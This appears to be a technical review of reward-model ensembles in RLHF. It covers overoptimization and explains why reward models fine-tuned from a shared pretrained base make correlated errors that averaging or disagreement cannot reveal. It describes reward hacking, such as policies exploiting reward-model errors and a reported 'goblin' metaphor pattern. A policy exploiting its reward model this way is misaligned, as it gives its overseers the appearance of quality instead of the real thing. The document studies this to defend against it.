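# Correlated errors among reward models fine-tuned from a shared pretrained base

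## How reward models are trained, combined and exploited

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and predicts, as a number, how much people would like the answer. Developers use these scores to pick the best of several answers from a language model, or to train the language model itself, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Every reward model makes mistakes, and optimizing against its scores tends to favour answers that exploit them. One defence is to train several reward models and combine their scores, on the assumption that if one model overrates an answer, the others will not. This assumption is least reliable when all the reward models start from the same pretrained language model, because they then tend to overrate the same answers. On those answers, the combined score is no more reliable than a single one.

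The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons between answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they optimize the language model, now called the policy, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. RLHF is now one of several training stages, alongside instruction tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which needs tasks where a program can check the result. Reward models cover what a program cannot check, mostly style and preferences that people find hard to put into rules.

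### From language model to reward model

A language model's last layer turns its internal representation of a text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To make a reward model, engineers replace this layer with a much smaller one that outputs a single number. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes this replacement for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following version of GPT-3. In the usual design, the new layer is a linear function of the network's final hidden state, a long vector of numbers, at the last token of the answer. If h(x, y) is that vector for prompt x and answer y, the score is r(x, y) = w·h(x, y), where w is a vector of weights with random starting values. All the other weights come from pretraining, so two reward models with the same pretrained base initially differ only in w, though fine-tuning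 normally adjusts the inherited weights too.

The training data are pairs. An annotator sees a prompt x with two answers and marks the better one, y⁺, and the worse one, y⁻. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns a difference in scores into a probability:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Fitting the reward model by maximum likelihood then means minimizing the average, over all pairs, of

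L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

Two equal scores give a probability of one half and a loss of log 2, about 0.69. If the better answer leads by 2 points, the probability is 88% and the loss drops to 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13, so pairs that the model ranks wrongly have most of the influence on training. The labels are also noisy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that human annotators typically agree with one another on only 60 to 75% of pairs. The paper's reward models reached 60 to 75% accuracy on validation data.

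### A constant that comparisons leave open

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding any quantity C(x) to every score for prompt x therefore changes neither the predicted preference nor the loss. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proved in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that two reward functions that differ only by such a quantity also lead to the same optimal policy under the usual training objective, so the choice of C(x) does no harm when there is a single reward model.

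The arbitrary constant in each reward model's scores for a prompt causes problems when several models are combined. Suppose model A scores three answers to a prompt 1, 2 and 3, while model B scores them 12, 11 and 10. The two models rank the answers in opposite order, but A's score is always lower, so taking the minimum reproduces A's ranking and ignores B's. A median across more models has the same problem, and the spread of the scores mostly measures the gap between the arbitrary constants. Only the mean's ranking is unaffected, because a constant in one model shifts the average of every answer to that prompt equally.

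Training on preference pairs determines a reward model's scores only up to a constant for each prompt, so scores from different ensemble members may not be comparable. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by adding a penalty to the training objective, η·(r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))², where η is a small positive number. Among equivalent reward models, the penalty favours one whose two scores in each pair sum to roughly zero, which puts the members on a common scale. Another remedy is to shift the scores so that they average zero for each prompt. Reward models trained on labels for single answers (factual or not, toxic or not) have no free constant and need no adjustment.

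### Two ways of optimizing against a score

Optimization moves the policy away from its starting point, and researchers measure how far with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a starting policy π₀ and an optimized policy π, the KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over answers y that π produces for prompts x. It is zero when the policies are identical, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

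The simpler method, best-of-n selection, leaves the policy's weights alone. One samples n answers, scores them all and returns the highest. The result, in the words of *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), is a "mildly optimized policy" that needs no training. A short calculation gives its distance from the start. Replace each answer's score by its rank u, the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher. For one random answer u is uniform between 0 and 1, and the highest of n independent ranks has density n·u^(n−1). The divergence of that density from the uniform one is

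∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log(n·u^(n−1)) du = log n − (n−1)/n.

This comes to 0.19 nats for n = 2, 1.84 for n = 16 and about 10 for n = 60,000. The distance grows quickly at first and then very slowly, because each further nat needs nearly three times as many samples.

The formula is an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024), although many papers state it as an equality. The equality assumes that no two sampled answers are the same. Their counterexample is a policy with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. However large n becomes, selection can at most return the better answer every time, which gives a divergence of log 2, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when n² times the probability of the most likely answer is far below 1. That condition should hold for long free-form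 answers at moderate n, but it fails for yes-or-no answers.

Reinforcement learning does change the weights. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (usually proximal policy optimization, PPO) makes high-scoring answers more probable. The standard objective is to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀),

where β sets the price of moving away from the starting policy. The penalty serves to keep the policy among the kinds of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and to stop it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring ones. The exact optimum is π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β), which also shows why C(x) drops out: it multiplies the weight of every answer to a prompt by the same factor.

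Lambert describes the KL penalty as still the most popular regularizer in 2026. The penalty grows with the policy's distance from the reference model, whether or not the reward model is wrong there, so it also discourages large changes that are real improvements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early. At a given divergence, it raised the reward model's score without any measurable gain in true quality, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings. They also found that reinforcement learning needs far more divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, so divergences under the two methods are not directly comparable.

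### Overoptimization and reward hacks

Overoptimization means optimizing a reward model so far that its score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Part of this comes from selecting answers by their score. If a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed, the answer with the top score is likely to have a large positive error as well as good quality. On average, its quality exceeds the mean by only a fraction of its lead in score, Var(quality)/(Var(quality) + Var(error)). With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is error. But in this simple model, average quality still rises with the score, though more slowly, and never falls.

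Gao and colleagues measured something worse. Human labels are expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the human and label 100,000 pairs of answers. (A stand-in for true quality of this kind is a reference evaluator.) They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, optimized against the small ones and watched the large one. Its score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain under best-of-n followed

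R(d) = d·(a − b·d),

with a and b depending on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. They settled on this form with data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000. Independent normal errors cannot produce such a fall, so the errors that selection turned up must have had some other structure.

Larger reward models and more preference data both help, but the returns on data are slow. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter reference evaluator and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, varying the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000. The best attainable gain grew as the square root of log M. In their theory, a dataset can support a divergence of roughly log M, up to a constant, so ten times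 as many comparisons allow about 2.3 more nats. This is a good reason to look for remedies other than more labels when optimizing much harder.

A reward hack is a specific feature of answers that raises the score without raising true quality. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a fairly harmless example. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models used goblins and gremlins in their metaphors increasingly often. The cause was a reward signal for a "Nerdy" personality, which scored answers containing those words above other answers to the same problem in 76.2% of the datasets the company audited. The company had not intended this, and the pattern spread to conversations with the Nerdy personality switched off.

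### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of m reward models and a rule for combining their scores into one. The argument for using one assumes that the members' errors are independent. If each of five reward models independently has a one-in-ten chance of overrating some bad answer, all five overrate it once in 100,000 cases. Averaging the scores also helps, because one member's overestimate offsets another's underestimate, and the variance of the averaged error shrinks in proportion to 1/m. A policy can then gain little by exploiting the errors of any one member.

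The rules differ in how they treat a score that differs from the rest. Suppose five members score an answer 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and the 6 is a mistake. The mean is 2, so one badly wrong member can still raise a bad answer's score. The median is 1, and it ignores a minority of outliers however extreme they are. The minimum is also 1, and it guards against overrating as long as at least one member does not overrate the answer. Mean minus standard deviation gives 2 − 2 = 0, since it lowers the score of any answer on which the members disagree. Coste and colleagues call using the minimum worst-case optimization. Instead of the standard deviation, they subtract the variance times an adjustable weight from the mean, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimization.

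If all five members give the answer a 6, every one of these rules returns 6, so an ensemble needs members that differ. The way that takes the least compute is to change the fine-tuning seed, the random number that fixes the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the preference data. Giving each member its own subset of the preference data takes almost as little compute, but Coste and colleagues avoided it because smaller training sets made their reward models worse. Changing the pretraining seed alters the initial weights of the whole network and the sample of text it learns from, but requires a full pretraining run for each member. One can also fine-tune models from different families, which differ in architecture and pretraining data as well. The first two methods produce a same-base ensemble, and the last two produce a multi-base ensemble.

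All of this depends on underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data like the training data but behave differently on other kinds of data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested models on medical images, language and other domains, and found that changing only the random seed could bring out such differences.

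They contrast this with structural failures, in which the training data favour the wrong feature. For example, one diagnostic model came to rely on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious skin lesions. Identically trained models should all share such a defect, so a vote among them will not expose it. Reward models from one pretrained base may fall somewhere between the two cases. The preference data do not fully determine which features the models rely on, but the shared base may lead every member to rely on the same ones. How much protection does an ensemble still give when its members' mistakes are not independent?

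## How much averaging helps when errors are correlated

Averaging cancels errors that are independent across ensemble members but not errors they share. How much it helps depends mainly on ρ, the correlation between two members' errors. If ρ is high, even a very large ensemble is only slightly more accurate than a single reward model.

### The variance of an average

Suppose that all members score answers on a common scale. The error of member i on an answer, eᵢ, is its score minus the answer's true quality. Assume for now that each member's errors average zero over the answers to a prompt, that all members have the same error variance σ², and that every pair has the same correlation ρ. The variance of a sum is the sum of all its variances and covariances. With m members there are m variances of σ² and m(m−1) covariances of ρσ², and dividing the sum by m divides its variance by m². The mean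 error ē therefore has variance

Var(ē) = (mσ² + m(m−1)ρσ²)/m² = σ²(1/m + ρ(m−1)/m).

This equals σ²/m when ρ = 0, as for independent errors, and σ² when ρ = 1, in which case averaging does not reduce the variance. The formula can also be written as ρσ² + (1−ρ)σ²/m. Adding members shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first unchanged, so the variance cannot fall below ρσ². For any ρ below 1, five members achieve 80% of the reduction that an unlimited number would, and ten achieve 90%.

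The effective number of members is the number of independent members that would give the same variance:

m_eff = m/(1 + (m−1)ρ).

As m grows, this approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, any number of members is worth at most two independent ones. *RoPoLL* (2026), which studied panels of language models as judges, applied this limit to measured correlations of 0.49 and 0.71 and got the equivalent of about 2.0 and 1.4 independent judges.

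The formula comes from survey statistics. Interviewers save travel by questioning several people in each village, but neighbours tend to give similar answers, so each extra interview adds less information. In 1965 the statistician Leslie Kish expressed this loss as a design effect, the factor 1 + (b−1)ρ by which the variance grows when each cluster contains b people. *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys* (Kish, Groves and Krotki, 1975) gives an example with b = 50 and ρ = 0.10. The design effect is 5.9, so 50 interviews are worth about 8.5 independent ones. An ensemble is like a single cluster of m reward models, and dividing m by the design effect gives m_eff. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) reached a similar result for estimates from dependent sources and described the upper bounds on their precision as "remarkably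 low". *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied Kish's formula to a panel of language-model judges.

The effective number can mislead when members differ in quality. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the formula gives a ratio of raw error variances only if all members have the same error variance. For unequal members, Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, divide the members' average variance by the variance of their mean error. This ratio still compares the ensemble with an average member rather than the best one. For example, two members with uncorrelated errors of variance 1 and 9 count as two effective members, but their mean has an error variance of (1 + 9)/4 = 2.5, so the better member alone would be more accurate.

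### Bias and covariance

So far the errors have averaged zero. Ueda and Nakano (1996), in *Generalization error of ensemble estimators*, derived a more general formula that allows for bias. If f̄ is the members' mean score for an answer and t is the answer's true quality, then

E[(f̄ − t)²] = bias² + var/m + (1 − 1/m)·cov.

The expectation is over repetitions of the training process. The right side contains the square of the members' average bias, followed by their average variance and the average covariance between pairs. Only the variance term shrinks to zero as the ensemble grows. The biases are averaged before they are squared, so biases in opposite directions cancel. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) therefore calls the first term the bias of the ensemble, as distinct from the average bias of its members. Reward models with the same base and the same preference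 data have the same bias, so their biases do not cancel.

A shared error can count as bias or as covariance, depending on what varies. If the pretrained base, the preference data and the answer being scored are fixed, and only the fine-tuning seed changes, the ensemble members' errors are independent but scatter around a common value that need not be zero. That value is a bias. Across many answers, the common value changes and all the members' errors shift with it, so the errors are correlated. Papers on ensembles use both descriptions, often for the same mistakes.

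*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) contains a simple case of the first kind. When a language model estimates a physical or geographical quantity many times, its bias on that question is the same in every sample, so the expected error of the average does not depend on the number of samples. The random scatter shrinks, which can make the average look more trustworthy than it is. In an example from *Decision System Engineering* (2026), twelve evaluators have independent noise, but their biases have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging reduces the noise to 0.29 times that of one evaluator, but it reduces the bias only as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would.

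### An example with three sources of error

Part of a reward model's error, D, comes from the preference data. For instance, if annotators tended to prefer confident answers, every model trained on their labels would probably overrate confidence. Another part, B, comes from the pretrained base and is shared by all reward models fine-tuned from it. The remainder, F, comes from the fine-tuning seed and is specific to each model. If the three parts are independent, their variances add up to σ², and the covariance between two models' errors is the sum of the variances of the parts they share.

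As an illustration, suppose the variances of D, B and F are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so that σ² = 1. Members of a same-base ensemble share D and B, so ρ = 0.6, and with five members the variance of the mean error is 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.4/5 = 0.68. Members of a multi-base ensemble, each with its own base, share only D, so ρ = 0.2, and with five members the variance is 0.2 + (0.4 + 0.4)/5 = 0.36.

| Members | Same-base variance | Same-base effective number | Multi-base variance | Multi-base effective number |
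|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.60 | 1.67 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 1.47 | 0.36 | 2.78 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 1.56 | 0.28 | 3.57 |
| Unlimited | 0.60 | 1.67 | 0.20 | 5.00 |

Two reward models from different bases are as accurate here as an unlimited number from one base. The two approaches can also be combined. With k bases and s fine-tuning seeds for each, the variance is

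Var(D) + Var(B)/k + Var(F)/(ks).

Five bases with five seeds each give a variance of 0.2 + 0.08 + 0.016 = 0.296. Extra seeds therefore help a little once there are several bases, but 25 separate bases would lower the variance to 0.232.

In real ensembles, the errors of two bases are probably correlated too, because pretrained models learn from much of the same text. This would move the figures for a multi-base ensemble towards the same-base figures. Giving each member its own subset of the preference data would make D less of a shared error, but the members would be less accurate.

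Accuracy has a similar ceiling. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, consider questions with one right and one wrong answer. Each scorer has a margin, the amount by which it scores the right answer above the wrong one, and it chooses correctly when the margin is positive. They assume that the margins are jointly normal across questions, with equal means, equal variances and one common correlation, and that the scorers have the best possible weights, which in this symmetrical case are equal. If the margins have mean μ and standard deviation s, the ensemble's accuracy is

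Φ(√m_eff · μ/s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Accuracy approaches 100% as m grows if the margins are uncorrelated, but otherwise it levels off at Φ(μ/(s√ρ)). This is a worked example in the paper, with strong assumptions, and not a general theorem.

If each ensemble member chooses correctly 70% of the time and the error correlation ρ is 0.6, averaging five members raises accuracy to 74%, and averaging an unlimited number raises it to 75%. If ρ is 0.2, five members reach 81% and an unlimited number reach 88%.

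If members differ in quality or correlation, unequal weights should do better than equal ones, and under the normal model the best weights can be calculated from the means and covariances of the margins. Wang and colleagues tested this on school mathematics problems, using four small language models to score candidate solutions and 200 problems to estimate the weights. For three of the models that wrote candidates, covariance-based weights came within about three percentage points of weights tuned directly on correct answers. For the fourth, Gemma 3, they reached 43% accuracy, no better than picking a candidate at random, while the tuned weights reached 63%. The covariance matrix in that case was nearly singular, so small errors in estimating it caused large errors in the weights. Near-duplicate members make the matrix nearly singular, so the method may be least reliable for ensembles that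 contain them, which are also the ones that most need it.

### Selection among many answers

Variance measures the error on typical answers, while best-of-n selection favours untypical ones. Suppose the ensemble's errors on n candidate answers are normal with mean zero and variance v. For any positive t,

exp(t·E[max e]) ≤ E[exp(t·max e)] ≤ n·exp(t²v/2).

The first inequality holds because the exponential function is convex, and the second because the largest of n positive terms is at most their sum. Taking logarithms gives E[max e] ≤ (ln n)/t + tv/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln n/v), where the bound becomes

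E[max e] ≤ √(2v ln n).

For n = 64, this bound is 2.88 for a single reward model with v = 1. For the five-member ensembles in the example, it is 2.38 when the members share one base and 1.73 when each has its own. The expected maximum is lower (about 2.34 for a single model with independent errors), but it also scales with √v.

Afrin and Shihab prove that the same expression limits how much an ensemble overstates the quality of its selected answer on average, ignoring any constant added to the scores of all answers to a prompt. They also prove that the selected answer is on average at most 2√(2v ln n) worse than the best candidate. Both results require errors with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, but the candidates need not be independent. For independent normal errors, the largest error grows as √(2v ln n) when n is large, but Afrin and Shihab do not establish that the loss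 in quality grows as fast as its bound.

Since v = σ²/m_eff, an ensemble can choose among n^(m_eff) candidates before its bound reaches that of a single model choosing among n. For n = 64, this means about 450 candidates for the five same-base members and about 104,000 for the five multi-base members. Even an unlimited number of same-base members would allow only 1,024. The KL divergence of best-of-n is roughly ln n − 1 for large n, so under these assumptions an ensemble can reach approximately m_eff times the divergence of a single model at the same bound.

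These figures are probably too optimistic for reward hacks, because a correlation is an average over all answers, and a hack may affect very few of them. Suppose five reward models have independent normal errors of variance 1, except that they all overrate one answer in a hundred by an additional 3 points. The correlation between their errors is only 0.08, and the effective number of models is 3.8. But 64 independently drawn candidates include at least one such answer 47% of the time. The ensemble overrates that answer by about 3 points, while the largest average of the independent errors would typically be near 1. The ensemble will select the hack unless another candidate is much better. Afrin and Shihab also caution that a covariance alone does not limit such extreme errors.

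### The policy that a growing ensemble leads to

The optimal policy under a KL penalty weights each answer's original probability by exp(r(x, y)/β), so a shared error of c points on an answer multiplies its weight by exp(c/β), however many reward models are averaged. With c = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the error multiplies the answer's odds against an equally good answer without the error by about 150.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a convergence result for ensembles that average their members' scores. It assumes that the members come from independent training runs of the same kind, that all scores are bounded, and that the policy is exactly optimal for its reward. Let r̄(x, y) be an answer's average score over all possible runs. As the ensemble size m grows, the true quality of the policy optimized against the ensemble converges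 to that of the policy optimized against r̄, and the expected gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√m. The ensemble therefore leads to the best policy available under the KL penalty if r̄ equals true quality, but to the policy that is optimal for the biased score if r̄ is biased.

Which errors remain in r̄ depends on how the runs differ. If every run starts from the same base and uses the same preference data, r̄ includes both D and B in full, and adding seeds brings the policy closer to one that exploits them. If each run also starts from a randomly chosen base, B averages out except for any error the bases share, but D remains.

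The proof uses the fact that, for any two rewards, the optimal policies differ in true quality by at most a constant times the typical difference between the rewards on the starting policy's answers. For scores between −R and R, the constant includes a factor of up to exp(2R/β)/β, which is about 7.4 when R = 1 and β = 1 but about 5 billion when R = 1 and β = 0.1. True quality on the same scale can differ by at most 2 points, so under a weak penalty the bound may be too loose to be useful for an ensemble of practical size. The paper includes no experiments with ensembles, and its theorem identifies the policy that a growing ensemble approaches but not how many members it takes to get close.

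### Other ways of combining scores

The median, the minimum and the mean minus the standard deviation do not avoid the problem. Let A be the mean or any of these rules, and add c to every member's score for an answer. The mean, median and minimum each rise by c, and the standard deviation stays the same because no score's distance from the mean changes, so

A(s₁ + c, …, sₘ + c) = A(s₁, …, sₘ) + c.

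The proof also covers the mean minus a multiple of the variance and any weighted average whose weights sum to one. If c applies to only some of the answers to a prompt, every rule raises their scores by the full c relative to the other answers.

The rules for combining scores differ only in how they treat the errors that members do not share. For the five same-base members in the example, assuming normal errors, the error variance is 0.68 for the mean, 0.71 for the median, 0.72 for the mean minus the standard deviation and 0.78 for the minimum. None of the rules can reduce it below 0.6, the variance of the error that all members share. The mean is the most accurate here, and the other rules make sense mainly as protection against a member that is badly wrong on its own.

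Disagreement between members does not reveal a shared error either, because adding c to every score leaves their spread unchanged. Afrin and Shihab prove that a shared error cannot be detected from the scores alone without further assumptions. They also show that the expected variance of the members' scores for an answer is σ²(1−ρ)(m−1)/m when the members share a scale. In the example, this is 0.32 for five same-base members and 0.64 for five multi-base members, so the same-base ensemble disagrees half as much even though the variance of its mean error is almost twice as large.

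## The 2022 test in which disagreement barely predicted error

Since disagreement cannot reveal a shared error, it may be a poor guide to error in a same-base ensemble. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, were the first to state this problem for reward models fine-tuned from a language model. They mainly wanted to reduce the number of labels needed. They estimated that 100,000 comparisons, at five minutes each, would take one person about four years of full-time work. If disagreement showed which comparisons a reward model had yet to learn, annotators could label only those. Gleave and Irving also hoped that a policy could learn to avoid answers with uncertain scores, but they did not train one.

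### What disagreement should measure

A reward model's prediction for a comparison can be uncertain for two reasons. The uncertainty is aleatoric if people differ about which answer is better, in which case more data will not make the outcome more predictable. It is epistemic if the model was trained on too few relevant examples, in which case more labels would help. A single predicted probability mixes the two, but an ensemble can in principle separate them. If two members each give the first answer a 50% chance of winning, the variance of their predictions is zero. If one gives it 10% and the other 90%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16, and a label would help show which member is closer.

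Gleave and Irving used this variance as their measure of disagreement. The arbitrary constant in each member's scores does not affect it.

### The ensembles and their data

The pretrained bases were small versions of Gopher, a DeepMind language model, with 117 million, 417 million and 1.3 billion parameters. All members of an ensemble started from the same base, each with its own random final layer, and fine-tuning adjusted the whole network.

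The members also learned from different samples of the data. For each member, a random draw gave each comparison a weight of 0 or 2 with equal probability, which stayed fixed throughout training. Each member therefore learned from about half of the comparisons, counted double, and any two members shared about half of their training comparisons.

The comparisons came from OpenAI's 2020 work on summarization, in which people chose between two summaries of a text. There were 92,858 training comparisons and 50,719 test comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, from a dataset called TL;DR. Another 2,284 comparisons of news summaries tested the models on unfamiliar material. Single reward models trained on all the TL;DR training data agreed with the human label on 61%, 62% and 65% of the test comparisons, in order of size. Their probabilities were well calibrated: when a model gave a summary a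 70% chance of being preferred, people preferred it about 70% of the time. But calibration concerns total uncertainty, so a model can be well calibrated even if it can't separate uncertainty due to gaps in what it has learned from uncertainty due to differences between annotators.

### Choosing which comparisons to label

In the first experiment, the 417-million-parameter model could obtain 4,096 human labels from the training data. For each label, the procedure drew 16 comparisons at random and chose one of them. Gleave and Irving compared four ways of choosing:

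- Random selection took any of the 16.
- Uncertainty sampling took the comparison with a predicted probability closest to 50%.
- Thompson sampling picked an ensemble member at random and took the comparison to which that member gave the highest reward.
- Variance selection took the comparison on which the members disagreed most.

Over five training seeds, none of the other three methods was significantly more accurate than random selection. The result was the same with 1,024 labels and on the news summaries.

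This kind of active learning can fail even if disagreement predicts error well. The selection rule may be a poor way to use disagreement, or all the comparisons in the pool may be about equally useful for training. Gleave and Irving therefore ran a second experiment without selection.

### Comparing disagreement with a known error

A human label records which summary one person preferred, not how likely people in general are to prefer it. To get exact probabilities, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model, which they called the oracle, on the full set of human comparisons and treated its predictions as the truth. They then sampled artificial labels from its probabilities and trained ensembles on a subset of the data with these labels. If the oracle gives a summary a 70% chance of winning, an ensemble that also predicts 70% has made no error, whichever summary the label favors.

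They measured the error on each comparison by the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the oracle's, then calculated the rank correlation between error and disagreement. It was at most 0.36, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variance in error. If error and disagreement were jointly normal with a rank correlation of 0.36, the one with more disagreement in a random pair of comparisons would have the larger error 62% of the time, versus 50% by chance.

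The correlation between disagreement and error rose with the number of ensemble members, from 0.25 with 3 to 0.36 with 42, and was modestly higher for larger base models. Resampling the data raised the average correlation slightly, but the 95% confidence intervals with and without resampling overlapped. Resampling may still have had an effect, because two such intervals can overlap a little even when the difference is statistically significant, but any effect was smaller than that of adding members.

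Gleave and Irving extrapolated that ensembles of thousands of models might give good enough estimates. This seems optimistic, because some of the improvement with ensemble size probably came from measuring disagreement more precisely. If the members' predictions are normally distributed, a variance calculated from 3 of them has a standard error as large as the variance itself. With 42 members, the standard error is 22% of the variance. Adding more members would remove the remaining noise but would not reveal shared errors.

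The figure of 0.36 is also hard to interpret without knowing the highest value possible. Even a perfect estimate of uncertainty gives only the typical size of an error, and the error on a particular comparison may be much smaller or larger. Suppose errors are normal with mean zero, and their standard deviation is twice as large on half of the comparisons as on the other half. A measure that identified the two halves perfectly would have a rank correlation of only 0.35 with the size of the error. Gleave and Irving did not estimate this maximum for their data. Their result shows that disagreement was a weak guide to error, but not how much better a more diverse ensemble would have done.

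### The proposed explanation

Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. In their account, fine-tuning needs few labels because the model stays close to its pretrained base, but this also keeps members that share a base close to one another. They suggested training several smaller language models instead of one large one, or building uncertainty into pretraining, for example with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network.

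They did not test this conjecture. They had no multi-base ensemble for comparison and did not report how strongly the members' errors were correlated. The weak correlation between disagreement and error would be expected if most errors were shared, but it could have other causes. Eisenstein and colleagues tested the conjecture directly in 2023 by comparing same-base ensembles with ensembles whose members came from separate pretraining runs.

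### Noisy labels, selection rules and uniform data

Gleave and Irving attributed the failure of uncertainty sampling to noisy labels. A predicted probability near 50% often means that people disagree about the two summaries, so one more label teaches the model little. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) found support for this on the same human comparisons, where its selection method worked much better with epistemic uncertainty than with total uncertainty. But noise is a less convincing explanation for the failure of variance selection, which passes over comparisons where every member's predicted probability is near 50%. Noisy test labels also can't explain the low correlation in the oracle experiment, because that experiment measured error against exact probabilities, though its training labels were still noisy.

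The selection rule matters more than Gleave and Irving supposed. They doubted that it alone could explain their result, because variance selection had worked in earlier research. Melo and colleagues trained an ensemble of small networks on top of a single frozen language model with 7 billion parameters, and selected comparisons in batches of 320. Selecting by disagreement alone was again no better than random selection on the Reddit summaries, even with base models of 70 and 140 billion parameters. One reason was redundancy, as only about 70% of the prompts in a batch were distinct. When the rule also favoured prompts unlike those already chosen, the reward model needed 33% fewer labels than with random selection. Both parts of the rule contributed to this reduction, so disagreement within a same-base ensemble was informative. Redundancy was probably a smaller problem for Gleave and Irving,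 who chose each comparison to label from a separate random draw of 16.

The same saving is evidence that some comparisons were more informative than others. If all had been equally informative, no selection rule could have done much better than random selection. In other settings, random selection can be hard to improve on. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues trained policies directly on preferences collected during training, and found that active selection gave negligible gains while taking about 20 times as long per update. They selected prompts by the entropy of the policy's answers and pairs by the difference in reward that the policy implied. Because they used no ensemble, we can infer little about disagreement from their result.

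### Reward models trained from scratch

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) was the earlier research that had encouraged Gleave and Irving. It used ensembles of three small reward models with no pretrained base, each trained on its own resampled data. People compared short video clips of simulated robots or Atari games, and the system selected the pairs on which the three models' predictions varied most. By Gleave and Irving's count, this method needed fewer labels than random selection in about three quarters of the tasks. Christiano and colleagues, however, called the variance "a crude approximation" and reported that selecting by it worsened performance in some tasks.

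The contrast fits the conjecture about pretraining, but it cannot isolate the effect of a shared base because the two studies also differed in other ways. When Christiano and colleagues compared variance selection with random selection, they calculated labels from the task's true reward, which avoided the noise of human judgments about summaries. Their policy also kept changing during training and produced new kinds of behaviour to ask about, while Gleave and Irving chose from a fixed pool.

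### Later ensembles on a single base

Several later methods have successfully used uncertainty estimates built on one pretrained model. Irving also co-authored *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Asghari and colleagues, 2022), which added a small uncertainty-estimating network to BERT, an early pretrained language model. By choosing uncertain examples first, the method matched the usual performance on a set of language-understanding tasks with half as many labels. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) applied a similar network to reward models. It used Thompson sampling to choose the two answers in each comparison, and needed far fewer comparisons than passive collection to reach a high level of performance.

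Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, built 100 ensemble members on one Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. Each member's score includes the outputs of a small, fixed random network and a trained network. Training makes the trained network compensate for the random one on familiar answers, so the members come to agree there. Where data are scarce, training does not force this compensation, and the members' scores spread out even though they all use the same internal representation of the text.

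For each prompt, their method generates 16 answers and selects the pair with the most disagreement for labeling. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched a conventional method that used 200,000. Some of this gain came from updating the reward model and the policy continually as labels arrived, which helped even without the ensemble. The labels came from a larger reward model that simulated human choices.

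*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) tests disagreement more directly. The method generates 20 answers to each prompt, and each ensemble member votes for the best one. Prompts with divided votes go to an outside labeller, and the ensemble's average prediction labels most of the rest. In the control, the same share of prompts went to the labeller but was chosen at random. Selection by disagreement gave a higher average win rate at every label budget and did better overall in all three paired runs. Three runs are few, and the result may not carry over to human annotators because the labeller was a noise-free reward model.

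Disagreement may not be the best basis for selection even when it is informative. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) also placed an ensemble of small networks on one frozen base and compared several ways of choosing pairs. Choosing pairs with a large predicted difference in quality produced better training data than choosing the most uncertain pairs, and it matched or exceeded existing methods with as little as one sixth of the annotated data.

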